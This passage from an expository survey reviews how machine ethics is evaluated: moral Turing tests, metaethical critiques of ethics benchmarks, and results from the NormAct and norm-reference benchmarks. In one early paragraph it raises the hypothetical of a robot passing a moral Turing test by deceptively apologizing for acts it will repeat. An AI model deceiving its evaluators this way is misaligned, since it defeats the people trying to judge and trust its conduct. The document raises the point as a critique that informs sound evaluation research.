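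Some researchers regard the test as a realistic goal for machines that learn. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* argues that the principles of reinforcement learning can help explain how people make moral judgements, and that the results can guide the design of machines that could pass it. Its example is a grid world in which an agent learns to balance profit against fair dealing.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that passing a moral Turing test is insufficient because imitation leaves room for deception and poor reasoning. A robot might pass by apologizing movingly for things it will do again, or it might reason poorly about moral questions, as people often do. They also argue that imitation can set the standard too low. A robot that could monitor every room for falls would not need to do so if it only had to match a human carer, who can be in only one place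 at a time.

They propose verification instead. Designers should build the system to represent its norms explicitly and to make decisions in a way that people can inspect and use to reliably predict what it will do. This suits symbolic controllers, which already contain explicit rules. But somebody has to state the norms to verify against, which the moral Turing test was meant to avoid.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, add that existing versions of the test measure conversation, whereas morality is mainly about action. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, for example, 299 US adults rated written moral evaluations without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated those by GPT-4, a language model from 2023, above people's on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. These ratings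 don't show how a robot controlled by the model would treat a sleeping resident. They also point to a weakness of imitation tests, since a judge might identify the machine because its answers are better.

Antipov's review, *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing* (2025), finds that newer variants of the moral Turing test also have fundamental limitations, including the problem of imitation and the machine's lack of understanding. Antipov still sees practical value in developing criteria for the ethical verification of AI. Human judges could help by watching what a robot does, without having to guess whether it is a machine.

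### Does a test of ethics have correct answers?

Verification requires a standard, and some philosophers doubt that a correct one exists. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. A benchmark consists of a set of cases and a metric, which requires a correct answer to each case. They argue that this presupposes both moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and that we can discover those facts. Both claims are controversial. Emotivists, for example, hold that moral statements express feelings and are neither true nor false, while error theorists hold that they are all false.

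Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A car that scored well against these answers would agree with the average player, but calling it ethical for that reason would ignore the is-ought gap. The cases are also moral dilemmas, which by design have no right answer. Philosophers use them to show conflicts between theories and intuitions.

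LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if moral facts exist, no set of cases can include all the rare situations, because a robot can meet endlessly many. They recommend asking how well a system is aligned with certain values, which requires researchers to say whose values those are.

The objection is persuasive against a company that advertises its robot as "ethical" because of a test score, but it is less damaging to tests of norms. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that it may be possible to benchmark social conventions, as long as researchers recognize that these vary between groups. A survey could establish whether the residents of a nursing home demand that visitors wait for an answer, because this is a fact about the residents and would hold even if there were no moral facts. Passing a test based on that survey would mean that the robot follows the norms of this home, without implying that the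 norms are good.

Two of their arguments also go too far. Constructivists hold that a moral claim can be correct because suitably placed people would agree to it, so a correct answer need not be a fact independent of everyone's views. And a limited set of cases can't certify that a robot will always behave well, but it can expose failures and help us compare systems, just as a brake test can reveal an unsafe car without covering every road.

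### NormAct: keeping unspoken norms

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether AI models apply norms that nobody has mentioned. Both show what a score can hide, though neither involves demonstrations.

The 550 scenes in *NormAct* cover eleven everyday tasks, such as crossing a road, queuing, and finding a ball in a friend's house without entering a private bedroom. Zhao and colleagues scored the goal and the norm separately, and counted a violation along the way even if the robot reached its goal. They recorded the "joint success" rate, the share of trials in which a model reached the goal without violating the norm. In their June 2026 paper, they tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors.

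| What the models were given | Norm kept | Joint success | Failed to identify the norm | Sacrificed the goal or the norm for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 24.7% | 20.3% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
| A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 43.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| The specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

Stating the rule mostly solved the problem of identifying it, but the models then had more trouble combining it with the goal. The clearest case is a task in which a lost robot has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. As shares of all trials, compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7% when the rule was stated, but joint success fell from 56.0% to 42.7%, a drop that measuring compliance alone would have missed.

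The scoring rules can also be too generous. In another task, the robot's goal is to get a teddy bear, and a person is in the way. By the published criteria, the robot reaches its goal if it either takes the bear or speaks to the person, and it keeps the norm if it speaks first or never tries to take the bear. A robot that only speaks to the person therefore meets both criteria. This may help explain the joint success rate of 97% in this task when the models had the rule.

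Zhao and colleagues had a person check 240 automatically scored outputs, and the person agreed with 238 of the scores. But the person used the same criteria, so this check could not reveal a problem with the criteria. The researchers scored only the models' actions, not their written reasoning, because a model can describe a norm and still violate it.

One experiment comes close to using a learned norm. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on computer-generated pictures paired with descriptions of the relevant evidence and norm. The small model then wrote a reminder for each scene, identifying the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. Gemini 3 Pro's joint success rose from 19.5% to 46.0% with these reminders, and was 59.6% when it had the specific rule.

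### Which mug?

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use norms to work out what a speaker means. If one mug is clean and two are dirty, someone serving drinks who asks for "the mug" probably wants the clean one, while someone washing up probably wants a dirty one.

The researchers wrote 120 scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected got the most votes or tied for the most. A program then varied the objects and settings to produce 9,000 cases, 1,000 for each of seven norms and each of two conflicts between norms. The twelve models, released in 2024 and 2025, were two sizes of Granite 3.1, two of Phi-3, Phi-4, two of Llama 3, three of Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1.

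| Model | Description of the scene | Description and logical facts | Description, logical facts and list of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 45% | 44% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Smaller Llama 3 | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |

Restating the scene as logical facts made little difference on average, but listing the norms helped nearly every model. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models don't know unstated norms well but can follow norms they are given.

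The scores are hard to interpret because people did not agree on the answers. In the 51 scenes the researchers kept, people chose only the expected object in about half of their responses, and chose it together with others in about a third. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was no higher than 0.22 for any norm and below zero for several. GPT-4.1's 57% may therefore be no worse than a typical person's score, although the comparison is rough because people could select several objects and saw only the original scenes.

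A simpler explanation for the 99.6% is that the list contained the same norms the researchers had used to decide which answers were right. The result shows that GPT-4.1 can apply a short list of rules to simple scenes. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to give a model explicit norms learned from demonstrations, but a learned list would contain mistakes, and the study does not show how they would affect a model's answers.

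### What an evaluation should report

- Whether the demonstrators were people or software, how many there were, and who chose them.
- What the researchers supplied in advance, including the propositions, the possible forms of rule and any known goals.
- Whose norm counts as correct, and how far the people concerned agree on it.
- Task success, compliance and joint success, with violations counted under the community's norm as well as the learned rule.
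- Separate results for each norm, and for places and emergencies that differ from the recordings in ways that matter to it.
- What any proof assumes about the robot's sensors and surroundings.
- Whether people outside the research team could find and correct a mistake, and what the people affected thought of the robot.
- The names and dates of any AI models tested.
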